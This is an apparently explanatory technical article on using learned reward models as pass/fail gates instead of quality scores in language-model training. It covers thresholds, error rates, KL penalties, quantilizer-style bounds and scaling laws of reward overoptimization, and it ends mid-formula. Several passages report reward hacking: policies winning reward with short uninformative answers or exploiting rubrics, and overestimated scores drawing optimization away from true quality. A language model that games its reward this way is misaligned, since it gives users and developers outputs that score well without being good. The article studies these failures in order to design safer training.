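# Using a learned reward model as a pass/fail gate instead of a quality score

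## Reward models, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. AI developers use these numbers to train language models and to pick the best of several outputs, because people can recognise a helpful answer far more easily than they can write a formula for one. Developers can also use the same kind of model to check whether a response has one required property. The reward model then becomes a gate, which is a learned classifier with a threshold that only accepts or rejects responses. The property that the gate checks is its contract. A response can satisfy the contract and be poor in every other way, and the gate can also accept a response that lacks the property or reject one that has it.

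### Scores without a zero point

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy". For any prompt, this language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Training changes those probabilities, and the reward model determines which rise and which fall.

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator (a person, or these days often another AI) reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns many such picks into scores. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, writes it like this for two responses A and B with scores r(A) and r(B):

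P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the difference of 1 gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. If a second reward model scores every response 16.5 lower, A scores −14.5 and B scores −15.5, but the chance is still 73%. No number of comparisons could distinguish the two models, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

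A Bradley-Terry score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a score of −14.5, which is neither good nor bad on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same point in terms of probability, noting that differences between scores predict preferences, while the absolute value "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning".

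The unknown constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by some function of the prompt, and proves that equivalent functions predict exactly the same preferences. Annotators never compare answers to different prompts, so the data can't place those answers' scores on a common scale. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI chose the zero by hand for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, shifting all scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. This shift sets the average over all prompts, but the correct zero for any particular prompt is still unknown.

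A cut-off chosen on one dataset can pass a much larger share of responses on another. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six reward models, setting each one's cut-off at the raw score that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of responses with human ratings. The same cut-offs kept 26 to 35% of the other half, which is tolerable, but they kept 46 to 60% of the related dataset HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. HelpSteer2 has different responses and different raters, so some of that rise could reflect better answers, but a developer couldn't tell from the scores alone whether it did.

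Raw scores can still be useful for comparing responses across prompts. In the same experiments, the top 30% of HelpSteer responses by raw score had a mean helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a 0 to 4 scale, against 2.83 for a random selection. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score, measured on separate reference responses, the mean helpfulness of the selected set fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The per-prompt offsets evidently carry some information about quality, even for the three models trained only on pairs, although pairwise training does not guarantee this.

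The problem of a missing zero point is clearest in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score, even if all N are bad. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) propose giving annotators an "outside option", which lets them reject every response. This option has a score of zero by definition, so a response's score becomes the log odds that an annotator would pick it over rejecting everything. A score above zero then means that the response is acceptable for that prompt.

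A reward model still makes errors even when its zero is meant to separate acceptable from unacceptable responses. Rho and Lee tested theirs on 1,000 film-review prompts, using an automatic sentiment classifier in place of a human judge. As N, the number of responses sampled per prompt, rose from 1 to 32, the number of highest-scoring responses that scored above zero but were unacceptable rose from 104 to 210. When scores are noisy, picking the highest from a larger set is more likely to select an overestimate. The experiment was small and used simulated annotators, but this mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to its setting.

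### From a score to a verdict

Labeling each response on its own, instead of comparing responses, gives a meaningful zero more directly. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which developers train on solutions marked correct or incorrect, using the standard classification loss (binary cross-entropy). The model outputs an estimated probability that a solution is correct. The same method works for any property that annotators can mark yes or no.

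A threshold then turns the estimate into a pass/fail decision. With a threshold of 0.7, the gate accepts every response whose estimated probability is at least 0.7 and rejects the rest. Lowering the threshold can reduce the number of acceptable responses the gate rejects, but it can also increase the number of unacceptable responses it accepts. Developers normally choose the threshold using labelled examples kept out of training.

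Suppose a policy produces 1,000 outputs, of which 300 are acceptable. To know that, someone has to consult an oracle, a trusted source of true labels such as careful expert review, which usually costs too much to use all through training. The gate's verdicts fall out like this:

| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acceptable | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Unacceptable | 70 | 630 | 700 |
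| Total | 355 | 645 | 1,000 |

The 15 are false rejections and the 70 are false acceptances. Four figures describe the gate:

- Recall on acceptable outputs is the share of them that the gate accepts: 285 / 300 = 95%.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that get through: 70 / 700 = 10%. Machine-learning papers usually call it the false positive rate.
- Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are acceptable: 285 / 355 = 80.3%.
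- Youden's J is recall on acceptable outputs minus the false acceptance rate: 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. A perfect gate has a J of 1. A gate that accepts everything has a J of 0, and so does one that decides by coin flip.

This gate rejects nine in ten bad outputs, yet almost one in five of the outputs it accepts is bad, because most of the outputs it receives are bad. If only 100 of the 1,000 were acceptable, the same gate would accept 95 of those and 90 of the other 900, and precision would drop to 51.4%. Recall, the false acceptance rate and J would not change. Precision therefore depends on both the gate and the outputs it receives, and training a policy changes those outputs.

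J also has a limitation, because it weights both error rates equally. A stricter gate with 90% recall and a 5% false acceptance rate also has a J of 0.85, but it would accept 35 of the bad outputs in the table instead of 70 and reject 15 more good ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, includes checkers whose two error rates differ widely. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based answer checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.50. On other test sets, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its J of about 0.59 is fairly close to the language model's, even though the language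 model's more frequent error was accepting wrong answers.

### Recall of what?

Recall depends on which class counts as positive. In the table, the positive class is acceptable outputs. A team building a filter for violent content would more naturally treat violations as the positive class, and would report a recall of 630 / 700 = 90% and a precision of 630 / 645 = 97.7% from the same table. J is 0.85 with either choice.

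Anyone who quotes a recall figure for a gate has to name the class, because "high-recall gate" can mean two opposite things. Catching nearly all acceptable outputs requires a more lenient gate, which lets more violations through, while catching nearly all violations requires a stricter one, which rejects more good outputs. The two meanings are easy to confuse because a yes on a labelling form can also be either good or bad. The form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* has a yes/no item for whether the response satisfies a constraint in the instruction, where yes is good, alongside items for violent content and harmful advice, where yes is bad.

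### How training uses the verdict

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. Lambert's *Lecture 1* explains it with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, the reward is positive while the room stays near the target, and the policy is the rule for when to switch. For a language model, the state is a prompt and the whole response counts as one action. The policy generates responses, each gets a reward, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-reward responses become more probable. Designers often can't write down the reward for a language model as they can for a thermostat, so they use a reward model to supply it. When the reward model is used as a gate, the simplest reward is 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

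A learned reward is only a stand-in for what the designer wants, and a policy can drift towards outputs that score well without being good (reward hacking). The traditional defence is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of each output's log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the reference. An output that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference contributes log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.05, the penalty is about 0.035, which is small compared with a reward of 1 for passing a gate.

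The penalty is no longer standard. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists recent training recipes for tool-using models that omit it, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Lambert's own team found, on a model called TMax, that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and set β to zero. One reason Lambert gives for the shift is that developers now rely more on verifiable rewards, such as checking an answer against a key, which are less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. That argument depends on the checker being hard to exploit, and a yes-or-no output doesn't by itself make a learned gate hard to exploit.

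GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the gate accepts two of eight outputs, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted output gets +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. The update then makes the accepted outputs more probable and the rejected ones less probable. If the gate accepts all eight or none, every difference is zero and the group's rewards provide no training signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this is true no matter how many of the outputs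 were wrong.

GRPO also helps explain why the field has managed with scores that have no fixed zero. It subtracts the group mean, which cancels any offset shared by all responses to a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this suits reward models, which also learn by comparing responses to the same question. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, for training with a KL penalty, reward functions that differ only by such an offset have the same optimal policy. A designer can therefore ignore the zero point when training a policy towards better responses, but needs it to decide whether to accept a particular response.

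### Two choices that people run together

Moving from a quality score to a gate usually involves two separate changes. The output goes from graded to binary, and the property being judged narrows from overall quality to a single feature.

Labels can be graded or binary, and broad or narrow, in any combination. InstructGPT's labelers rated overall quality from 1 to 7, which is graded and broad, and marked whether a response contained sexual content, which is binary and narrow. Wang and colleagues built a reward model around a binary but broad principle, "helpfulness", where a response counted as a yes if all three annotators had called it mostly or perfectly helpful. They also describe an earlier system, RewardAnything, whose training labels are graded and narrow, rating responses on a five-point scale for each of 200 criteria.

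Wang and colleagues prefer binary labels because annotators disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and because it is harder to tell "concise" from "very concise" than "concise" from "not concise". When they had a language model extract yes/no principles from written human feedback, it marked only 13.8% as partly fulfilled, which suggests that most principles fit the binary form reasonably well. They prefer narrow labels because it is clearer what each one refers to. If annotators mark responses simply as good or bad, there is no way to know how much correctness, tone, length or other considerations influenced each label.

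Putting a threshold on an overall quality score turns the output into accept or reject, but doesn't change what the score measures. The score still reflects an unstated mix of qualities, so a fluent answer with one dangerous error can pass because it is fluent.

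## Choosing what the gate checks, and when a score is needed instead

A designer can avoid that problem by writing the contract before anyone labels an example. The contract must name one property that the classifier can decide from its inputs and that careful labellers will judge the same way. It also lists exclusions, the qualities that an accepted output may still lack. Without this list, people who hear that 98% of outputs pass will tend to assume that 98% are good.

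### A contract for summaries

Suppose a developer is training a model to summarise medical reports for doctors, and chooses the contract "no statement in the summary contradicts the source". The classifier receives the source and the summary in full, so it has everything it needs. One source describes a trial in which a drug cut strokes from 5% to 3% but raised serious bleeding from 1% to 2%, and advises against the drug for patients over 75. Five possible summaries would fare like this:

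| Summary | Verdict | Value to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| The drug cut strokes from 5% to 3% but raised serious bleeding from 1% to 2%. Not advised over age 75. | Pass | Useful |
| The drug cut both strokes and serious bleeding. | Fail | Wrong |
| The drug cut strokes from 5% to 3%. | Pass | Omits the bleeding and the age warning |
| A trial examined the effects of a drug. | Pass | None |
| The drug cut strokes and costs less than its rivals. | Pass | Includes an invented claim about cost |

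Only one of the four accepted summaries is good. The one that mentions only strokes is probably the most dangerous, because it is true to the source but could still lead a doctor to give the drug to the wrong patient. The claim about cost passes because nothing in the source concerns cost. A stricter contract, "the source supports every statement", would reject it, but labellers would have to agree on how much inference counts as support. The vague and incomplete summaries would still pass.

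The original contract therefore excludes completeness, relevance, clarity and usefulness. It also excludes two things that are easier to forget: support for claims the source doesn't address, and the truth of the source itself.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two small Qwen3 language models with a reward much like this contract. For each response, a search tool picked eight passages from saved web pages, and a larger model checked the response against them. The reward was 1 if the checker found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. They define a correct response as one that the evidence fully supports, but the reward checks only for contradictions. A response with a false claim on a point that none of the eight passages covered could still receive a reward of 1.

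The results were still good. On requests for biographies, the average number of claims per response fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). But the contract didn't cover informativeness, so the KL penalty was needed to keep responses informative. In one comparison, the policy got its reward by giving short, uninformative answers when the KL coefficient β was 0.001, and raising β to 0.003 kept its answers informative.

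### Inputs and labellers

Most properties are harder to check than a contradiction between two texts. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges of computer-using agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by clicking and typing. Each judge had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, based on the agent's written record of its reasoning and actions and the last five screenshots.

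Removing the written record lowered the judges' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and flipped 22.7% of their verdicts. Changing which screenshots they received shifted accuracy by less than half a point. The judges were relying mainly on the agent's own account, and in about two-thirds of their errors they accepted an unfinished task. A classifier with these inputs can decide whether the record looks like that of a finished task, but a designer who needs to know whether the task is finished should probably supply better evidence, such as the files the agent was supposed to change.

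People also sometimes found the question hard. Three annotators labelled each of 1,128 runs, and all three agreed on 75% of them. Two senior reviewers examined the other 282 together, and the team discarded 109 runs with quality problems, which left 1,019. Written rules settled some awkward cases in advance. For example, a run counts as a failure if the agent guessed the correct answer, or if a login page blocked the task, however sensibly the agent behaved. Without such rules, labellers would disagree on these cases and the classifier would learn from contradictory labels.

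A designer can find the missing rules with little effort by having three people independently label a hundred or so outputs, then reading the outputs they disagree on. If the labelers still disagree after the designer clarifies the rules, the property is probably too broad.

### What the narrow question buys

The most obvious gain is an absolute standard, which Rho and Lee obtained by letting annotators reject every response. This standard can also differ between prompts. People may demand more precision from a factual answer than from a poem, and the learned zero reflects that difference because annotators choose one of the responses or none for each prompt. The zero depends on how often annotators reject every response, so Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing the training data to make rejections more or less common.

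On hard prompts, the risk of accepting an overestimated response rises quickly with the number of candidates. Suppose that every candidate is unacceptable and noise gives each one a 2% chance of scoring above zero. The risk of a false acceptance is 2% with one candidate. With 32 independent candidates, the chance that at least one scores above zero is 1 − 0.98^32, or about 48%, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Rho and Lee derive the same pattern for prompts on which acceptable responses are rare. On easier prompts, extra candidates also add good responses that can score highest.

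Their remedy is to raise the threshold as N, the number of candidates, grows. They collect scores on prompts where the policy almost always fails, and choose the threshold τ so that the best of N responses is no more likely to pass than a single response was at zero:

F(τ)^N = F(0), where F(τ) is the share of those scores at or below τ

In the example above, when N is 32, only about one bad response in 1,600 could exceed the new threshold. In the film-review experiment, the threshold was 0.599 for 16 candidates and 0.748 for 32. The system generated 16 responses, checked the best one, and generated 16 more only if that one failed.

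Compared with taking the best of 32 at a threshold of zero, this cut false acceptances from 210 to 63 and raised precision from 88.0% to 94.3%, but recall on acceptable responses fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. Rho and Lee call the loss of quality negligible because the mean reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. That average doesn't measure the effect of withholding a third of the acceptable answers, which could matter a great deal in a customer-service system that passes every rejected case to a person.

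A yes-or-no answer about one property is also easier to audit. If a gate rejects a summary for contradicting its source, a reviewer can look for the sentence responsible, whereas nobody can check a 6.8 out of 10 that way. Wang and colleagues built a similar check into the training data for Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback (RLBFF). They started with 40,821 samples, each containing two responses to a prompt and written feedback on each response from up to three people. A language model turned the feedback into yes/no principles, such as "accuracy of information: yes", and had to quote the words that supported each answer. Wang and colleagues discarded the 2.2% of principles whose quotations did not match the feedback.

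The agreement filter was much stricter. It kept a principle only if each of the other annotators had raised one with a similar meaning, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers then checked a random sample of 126. Their majority view matched the extracted principle and answer in 88.9% of cases, though they agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.447, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

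Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model to answer yes or no for any prompt, response and principle. They compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses, and with a yes/no model that had learned only the broad principle of helpfulness. Each had to pick the better of two responses on two benchmarks:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---:|---:|
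| Bradley-Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes/no, trained on helpfulness only | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Yes/no, many principles, always tested on accuracy | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Yes/no, many principles, tested on one suited to each category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Switching to yes/no labels while keeping the broad question gained only 1.4 and 2.5 points. Most of the improvement came from training on specific principles and choosing a suitable one for each kind of test. However, these benchmarks measure how well a model ranks responses, not how accurately it accepts or rejects them. Wang and colleagues ranked responses by a graded number, the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and used the same number as the reward when training a policy. That policy, based on Qwen3-32B, improved from 44.0 to 55.6 on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests. RLBFF is therefore good evidence for narrow yes/no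 labels, but it did not test a gate.

*OSReward* illustrates how much harder it can be to judge quality than success. The best judge was 89.7% accurate on whether the agent had succeeded. The judges also rated successful runs on how efficient the agent had been and how well its actions matched the user's intent. The highest average any judge reached across these two ratings was 63.5%, measured as recall averaged over the levels of the scale.

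Those two percentages are not directly comparable, because efficiency had three levels and random guessing would score 33%. Intent gives a fairer comparison, since the human labels used only two levels, although judges could also choose a third. GPT-5.5, the best judge of intent, scored 58.7% on it, against 89.8% on success or failure when averaged in the same way. The number of levels can't explain most of that gap. Sun and colleagues found that judges gave the top rating for intent almost regardless of what the agent did, and suggest that a mismatch with the user's intent is hard to spot in the record. A pass/fail gate based on this rating would therefore work poorly.

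Success or failure was not always easy to judge either. On 284 hard runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, the best judge's accuracy fell to 69.7%. A judge that rejected every run would have been equally accurate. The best judge's Youden's J fell from 0.80 on the full set to about 0.40 on the hard runs.

Finally, a gate does not reward the policy for raising a score after an output is good enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) calls this satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. In its test, a reward model scored responses from −36 to 0 for harmlessness, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of those at −12 or above to be harmless. The paper concludes that a score of −12 is enough. But that threshold applies to one reward model and one set of prompts, and many developers would find a harmful response rate of several per cent unacceptable.

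### What it gives up

A gate does not rank the outputs it accepts. If a complete medical summary and an empty one both pass, they receive the same reward, and the empty one is easier to write. Once nearly every output passes, the gate also provides little signal for improving the policy.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a graded reward for factual precision, the share of claims that a checker finds supported. Their policy learned to write much shorter answers, because an answer with one correct fact scores as well as one with fifty. Rewarding detail as well still left irrelevant facts unpenalized. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, and it replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers point out that a model could recite the same Wikipedia article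 in answer to every question and score very highly on both precision and detail.

They then added a third term, which rewarded an answer when a language model preferred it to a reference model's answer. With all three terms, precision rose by an average of 23.1 points on six benchmarks, and the number of correct facts rose by 23%. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce these gains in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, but they trained for only a tenth of the original steps, so this was not a full test. They also found that 36% of the biographies their version of the model wrote contained claims irrelevant to the prompt. Excluding irrelevant claims from the scoring lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers.

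Raising the threshold would not filter out irrelevant answers, because a true answer satisfies the contract even if it is irrelevant. The designer has to check relevance separately, with a second gate or a score.

### The case for graded rewards

A binary verdict also discards information. With a threshold of 0.5, a gate gives the same reward to outputs with estimated probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99. Early in training, when almost nothing passes, a graded reward can favour a near miss over a much worse attempt, while a gate rejects both. Methods that learn from pairs of better and worse responses also cannot pair two responses with the same verdict. Chen, Asai and colleagues decided against building datasets of such pairs with their binary reward because it would have been inefficient.

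Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, tested directly whether the extra information helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on exam questions with reference answers written by experts. A verifier judged whether the model's final answer matched the reference. The binary reward was the verifier's verdict, 0 or 1, and the soft reward was the probability it assigned to a match. They ran both versions with three reinforcement learning algorithms and two verifiers, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 7 billion that they had trained to imitate it. The table gives accuracy on college-level questions in many subjects:

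| Algorithm | Verifier | Binary reward | Soft reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| REINFORCE | 7B | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| REINFORCE | 72B | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| RLOO | 7B | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| RLOO | 72B | 28.4% | 30.6% |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 30.3% | 28.8% |

Soft rewards did better with two of the algorithms and no better with the third. The 72B verifier also graded the final test, which could have favoured policies trained on its judgements, but its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's. On mathematics questions, the two kinds of reward scored within a point of each other in every comparison. Su and colleagues suggest that the verifier's judgements about mathematics are nearly always high-confidence. If so, its probabilities would be close to 0 or 1, and soft rewards would be nearly the same as binary ones.

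Graded rewards did not always help. When simple rules replaced the verifier, a soft reward for overlapping words did worse than a binary check for the reference answer (20.3% against 24.2% with REINFORCE).

Chen, Asai and colleagues found the opposite when they compared their binary reward with VeriScore, which measures the share of claims that the evidence supports. Both rewards reduced false claims, but VeriScore lowered the larger model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2, while the binary reward lowered it only to 53.9. Turning VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a threshold of 0.5 still harmed general quality, so the binary reward's advantage did not come from binary output alone.

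The two results may be compatible. Su and colleagues asked a narrow question, and their graded score was the verifier's confidence that the answer was yes. VeriScore gives partial credit, and a policy can raise its score by adding safe generalities or irrelevant facts. This explanation is tentative because the tasks were very different. If it is right, a designer can reasonably keep the classifier's probability when the property is hard to decide, but should be wary of rewarding the policy for showing more of the property.

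Partial credit across a checklist has similar weaknesses. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports that policies hacked the reward when trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. Its remedy is a second objective that requires each part of a response to be necessary and factually correct.

### Gate, score or both

A gate is usually enough when an output without the property would be unacceptable however good it was otherwise, and when it doesn't matter which of the outputs with the property the system returns. If either condition fails, the system usually needs a score.

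If the answer to the first question is yes, the designer needs a score, because other strengths can make up for a failure on the property. For example, a joke that runs slightly over a length limit may still be the best one. If both answers are no, a gate is enough. A hospital that releases every transcript that doesn't contain a patient's name has no need to rank them, and nothing else about a transcript can make up for including a name. If the first answer is no and the second is yes, the designer needs a gate for the property and a score for everything else. The medical summaries need both, since clear writing can't make up for a reversed finding, and a doctor would much rather have the complete summary than the vague one.

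Adding the property to a weighted sum does not have the same effect, because a sum permits trades. Without its third term, the reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used is:

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F), where T is the number of claims and F the number supported

With λ at 0.1, a response with nine claims, all supported, scores 1.13, while a response with 39 claims, three of them unsupported, scores 1.26. Amatya and colleagues report that the released code sets λ to 0, and at that setting both responses score 0.9. Accepting three unsupported claims to get 27 more supported ones might improve a general-purpose assistant, but it would not improve a medical summariser.

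*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* combines the two approaches by maximising one reward, such as helpfulness, while holding others to a threshold. On a safety dataset, its method beat the best earlier way of balancing several rewards by 22.3% on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4. But its formal constraint applies to the average expected reward over the model's possible next tokens, so a single response can fall below the threshold. If every output must have the property, the designer has to apply the gate to each output, either as a filter or as part of the reward.

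A pass/fail gate is suitable only if labellers can agree on which outputs have the property it checks. If they can't, a threshold will reject some outputs arbitrarily, and a graded score that preserves the uncertainty is safer until someone defines a narrower property that they can agree on.

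## What training against a gate does to a policy, compared with training against a score

Even with a well-chosen contract, the gate will accept some failures, either because the classifier erred or because the contract was too narrow. Training makes the policy produce more accepted outputs, both good and bad, and the designer needs to know which kind will grow faster. A short calculation gives the answer for an idealised form of training. That answer is fairly reassuring for a single prompt and less so for a mixture of easy and hard prompts, and it can be badly wrong for the gradient-based methods that developers use.

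### The best policy under a pass/fail reward

Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, and write b for the KL coefficient, since some formulas below use β for something else. For each prompt, the policy that maximises the average reward minus b times the KL divergence is:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the probability of output y under the reference model, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a gate, the middle factor is exp(1/b) for every accepted output and 1 for every rejected one.

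Take the gate from the earlier table, which accepted 355 of 1,000 outputs, and suppose that all 1,000 were answers to one prompt. The acceptance rate a is then 0.355, and after training it becomes:

a × exp(1/b) / (1 − a + a × exp(1/b))

That comes to 60% when b is 1 and 98.8% when b is 0.2. When b is 0.05, exp(1/b) is about 485 million, and practically every output passes.

Training multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same. The gate accepted 285 good outputs and 70 failures, so a policy that always passes produces good outputs 80.3% of the time, up from 30% for the reference. But the failures that the gate can't catch also rise, from 7% of all outputs to 19.7%. The 15 good outputs that the gate wrongly rejected disappear. If they shared a feature, such as an unusual format, the policy would stop producing it.

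As b approaches zero, the policy becomes the reference conditioned on passing. A developer could get the same distribution without any training, by sampling from the reference until an output passes. Each accepted output is 1/a times as probable as before, or 2.8 times in this example. The KL divergence is therefore log(1/a), or 1.04 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones). Any other policy that always passes has a larger divergence:

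KL(policy, reference) = log(1/a) + KL(policy, reference conditioned on passing)

The last term is zero only if the policy preserves the mix. The KL penalty is the only part of the objective that favours preserving it, since a policy that always repeated a single failure that the gate accepts would earn the same reward. Recent training recipes that omit the penalty therefore lose this guarantee.

### A ceiling on unforeseen costs

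The factor 1/a also limits harms that the designer never thought about. Give each output a cost c(y), which can be anything as long as it is never negative. The conditioned policy draws only accepted outputs, each at 1/a times its old probability, so:

average cost under the policy ≤ (1/a) × average cost under the reference

If 1 in 1,000 reference summaries contains a dangerous dosing error, at most 2.8 in 1,000 will contain one after training. The worst case is a gate that accepts every summary with such an error. A positive b lowers this maximum, because training then multiplies the probability of each accepted output by less than 1/a.

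Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proved the same kind of bound for agents she called quantilizers, which rank the actions in a trusted base distribution by expected utility and pick one at random from the top fraction. Picking from the top 10% gives an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% gives at most 100 times (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same ceiling on expected cost achieves higher expected utility.

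The ceiling is useful only if the base distribution is fairly safe. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, gives a reason to expect this when the base distribution imitates a human teacher. The teacher may forget to list some possible failures, but is unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. That argument is weaker for a language model, because its habitual mistakes may be ones that no designer would make.

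A gate also differs from a quantilizer because it fixes a threshold instead of a fraction, so its acceptance rate varies between prompts. On a prompt where only one reference output in 1,000 passes, the ceiling on expected harm is 1,000 times the reference level. Repetition raises the ceiling too, and MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where quantilizers do poorly. If an agent's task has ten steps and a gate with an acceptance rate of 0.355 checks each one separately, each step can multiply a sequence's probability by 1/0.355, or about 2.8. Over ten steps, some sequences of actions could become more than 30,000 times as probable as before. A gate with the same acceptance rate applied once to the whole run would keep the factor at about 2.8.

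### Why a score keeps pushing

With an ordinary score, the weight exp(r(y)/b) has no upper limit, and larger overestimates gain more weight. If b is 1, an output whose score is 5 points too high gets 148 times as much weight as an equally good output with an accurate score. Weakening the penalty by lowering b to 0.5 raises that factor to about 22,000.

Best-of-n sampling also favours outputs that the reward model overestimates, and does so more strongly as n grows. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches 1.04 nats between n = 6 and n = 7 and keeps rising. If a system samples until an output passes a gate, allowing more attempts does not strengthen this preference, because the first output to pass has the same distribution however many attempts are allowed.

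Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small model and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

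- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to the starting score at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. They found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the reference. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, although they warn that this could depend on their training settings.

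The fall in true quality implies that the errors in the scores either have more extreme values than a normal distribution or depend on quality. If a score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then on average a fixed fraction of any gain in score would be real (half, if quality and noise had equal variance). True quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would not fall.

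*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, another policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference in KL divergence. Heavy-tailed means that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference. A policy that produces outputs with rewards above 1,000 1% of the time gets an average reward of at least 10 from them, at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that produces outputs with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times also gets at least 10 from them, at a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If those high rewards are errors, the second policy is hardly better than the reference, yet the KL penalty on it is tiny.

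By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but using the best one 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the reward and over 13 nats to the KL divergence. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain what Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, because optimising for a high score can activate features that people dislike.

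Later work extended the measurements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much KL divergence a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and no training method can raise the average true reward by more than:

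σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

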